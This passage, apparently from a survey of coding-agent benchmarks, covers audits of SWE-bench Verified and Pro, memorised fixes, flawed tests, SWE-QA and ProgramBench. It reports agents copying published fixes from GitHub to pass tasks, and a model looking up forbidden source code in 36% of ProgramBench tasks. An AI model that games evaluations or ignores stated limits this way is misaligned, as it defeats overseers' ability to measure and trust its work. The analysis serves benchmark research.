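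Human programmers also search, run tests and retry, so these methods are not cheating, but they mean that the score reflects both the model and its tools. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured part of the tools' contribution by running three models with three different scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The mini-swe-agent scaffold provides only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

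| Tasks solved (%) | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The extra tools made little difference to the two stronger models. However, every scaffold let the model run code, so the experiment can't measure how well the models would do by reading alone. Running code probably helped. Among runs of similar length in the same language and scaffold, an agent that ran tests after its last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task.

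The choice of problems also limits what a score means. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, conclude that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bug fixes in familiar projects. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) similarly argues that the later SWE-bench Pro tests the ability to turn a description into a working change, not the full range of software engineering.

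### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the benchmark was limiting progress, OpenAI examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found that 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

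The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue was a request for Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it, so an agent can add the feature correctly and still fail with an import error.

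In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function that finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. The developers fixed this along with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing solution but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

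The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84%, only a few points above the best score at the time.

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A test that depends on an unstated name can therefore reward memory of the project's later history.

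OpenAI then looked for memorised fixes directly. It had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the original fix, and for the strongest cases a judge model checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes:

- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code of the astronomy library Astropy word for word.
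- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identification number and reproduced the changed lines of code.
- GPT-5.2 received part of the description of the Django login issue and wrote the condition `username is None or password is None`. The issue is about usernames, so the model probably remembered the part about passwords.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact original fix, but the model put the check at the start of the method, where it would reject valid logins that supply an email address. GPT-5.2 did label its answer approximate, and the prompt had presented the exchange as a memory game. Even so, the answer shows that a model can memorise the wording of a fix and still get the fix's behaviour wrong.

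OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It published examples of memorised fixes but not how many problems each model had memorised, so the effect on scores is unknown.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a list of requirements and the names of new functions, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. In eight months, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

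OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports a second audit. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated these in the projects, running tests where useful. A researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates from the two results that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

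Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the audit found misleading instructions and tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution. In one task, which is to convert table-of-contents entries to text, the instructions show one space before a vertical bar but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The estimate could be too low, because nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The two results also aren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after making a first judgement on their own. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task, which prevents outsiders from checking the findings.

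Models can still pass some broken tasks, since one had already passed 80.3% of the set. Weak tests make some tasks easier, and a model may also guess or remember an unstated detail, or copy the published fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

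OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution, so OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

### The makers' revision

Scale AI, the company that created SWE-bench Pro, released a second version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% of the original set. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of those tasks had defects in the grading software or environment, and many of the repairs only narrowed which tests the software ran.

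In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions left out. For example, when asked to list the applications on a Mac, two agents reported one as "Sample.app", which fit the instructions, but the test expected "Sample". The researchers added the missing details to the instructions, but discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the original developers happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would have given the solution away. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each corrected task from the new instructions alone.

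They also blocked access to GitHub. One leading model had copied fixes from the site in 351 of the tasks it solved, and without access it solved only 237 of them.

| Model | Scaffold | All 642 tasks (%) | 51 hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9 | 58.8 |
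| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2 | 52.9 |

These scores suggest that flaws in the benchmark held back the strongest agents more than a lack of ability did. But the original fixes are older than the models, so a model may have seen them in training and could reproduce them even with the network blocked. The clearer instructions also leave less to work out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines this problem, which arises whenever a benchmark's makers take names or requirements from the reference solution to make a task fair.

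### How much the flaws change the results

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated how often tests reject correct fixes. One of their examples is a Django issue about a date field that crashes when a request contains a very large year. The test requires the field to return "0-0-0", although the issue only reports the crash. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

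They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a reasonable correct fix could fail a task's tests, and flagged the task only if both models answered yes. In a trial on tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Nearly all leading agents solve the fair tasks used in the trial, so false alarms may be more common on harder tasks. Across the full benchmarks, the method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

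Aggarwal and Hu next had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged. The gap between the two figures is still good evidence that the original tests had rejected many correct fixes. Counting all the newly accepted patches would raise the scores of the top 30 submissions by up to 12 percentage points.

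Tests can also be too weak, as in HumanEval. *TestJack* (2026) audited passing runs and rejected 7.6% of them on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. This lowered the overall success rates from 80.5% to 74.4% and from 51.4% to 36.4%, respectively. The two kinds of error shift a score in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Comparisons between agents may be more reliable than the scores themselves. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a model rate only the patches that failed on SWE-bench Verified, and the resulting ranking of agents closely matched the usual one.

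Rankings are less stable when agents have similar scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS study, which added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. About 20% of the top 30 submissions' previously passing patches failed the new tests, and every submission changed rank.

### Questions about a repository

An agent can produce a working patch without being able to explain the code around it. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) test explanation in *SWE-QA* with 720 questions about 15 Python projects. To find out what developers want to know, they used a language model to extract about 127,000 questions from GitHub issues. "How" questions were the most common, at 35.2%, followed by "where" questions at 28.4%.

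Peng and colleagues turned the common question types into templates, such as one for finding the subclasses of a given class. A model filled in the templates with details from each project, and people selected and refined the resulting questions. Another model drafted the answers from relevant parts of the code, with help from experienced developers. Two experts then checked each answer, and a third joined them if they disagreed. On average, a question involves about nine functions in three files.

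The questions differ in how much a text search helps. One asks where a class sets its `strpath` attribute, and searching for that word would find the place or at least narrow the options. Another is about a method's return value but describes the method only by its role, so an agent has to identify the method before answering.

A correct explanation can be worded in many ways, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each answer against a reference answer. It gave up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence. The best system, GPT-5.1 with the OpenHands scaffold, averaged 70.79 out of 100.

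That score is hard to interpret because correctness counts for only a fifth of it. An answer with no points for correctness, half marks for completeness and full marks for the rest would score 70, almost the same as the best system's average. Peng and colleagues found that human graders largely agreed with the model's grades, which makes large grading errors less likely, but people can also be too generous to a fluent answer. Models did better on open-ended "how" and "why" questions than on narrow ones, perhaps because a plausible explanation is easier to produce, and harder to mark wrong, than a precise fact.

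Models may also know popular projects from training. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) therefore includes less familiar projects and removes questions that several strong models could answer from memory. Correct answers to the remaining questions are better evidence that a model has used the code, but the filtering also selects for questions that those particular models found difficult.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) covers answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Experts wrote new problems for all three instead of taking them from old issues. A model therefore can't recall a published answer to the same question, but it may still remember the project.

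### ProgramBench: rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In SWE-bench and SWE-QA, an agent can read the code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. It has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, with no internet access.

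Suppose the program sorts the lines of a file, and the documentation mentions an option for sorting by number but doesn't explain where a line without a number should go. The agent can find out by running the program on a file that contains "10", "9" and "apple". Four of the leading models spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*.

The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Another agent, which could see the source code, wrote the tests by trying many inputs and recording what the program did. Yang and colleagues kept a test only if the original program passed it every time and a dummy program failed it. The tests check only behaviour that a user can observe, so they can't require a hidden function name. The researchers also looked for tests that used undocumented options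 and found none.

None of the nine models completely rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. GPT-5.4 didn't reach that level for any of them, but it took only 16 actions per task on average, compared with 93 for Claude Opus 4.7. Its result may reflect when it stopped working more than what it could have done. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

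A copy succeeds only if it passes every test, and the median program has 770. If a copy had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, it would have about a 0.04% chance of passing them all. At 99.9% per test, the chance would be 46%. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that nobody could meet this standard. Yang and colleagues reply in effect that an agent can discover any behaviour the tests require by running the original program. That makes each test fair, but an agent can't try every input, and it doesn't know which ones the tests use.

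ProgramBench tests a model's knowledge of what a program does without showing the model the source code, so misleading variable names and comments can't affect the result. However, the model must also choose good experiments and write a large program, and a failure could come from either. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can follow existing code.

A model might also have memorized the original source code, since all the programs are public. To check for this, Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which could mean either that those models had relied on memorized code or that the new language was less suitable. All three GPT models improved by 4.2%, possibly because the rule led them to languages they handled better. When Yang and colleagues instead allowed internet access, memorization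 mattered less because the agents could look up the code. A panel of nine model judges found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, mostly looking up source code, although the instructions had forbidden it.
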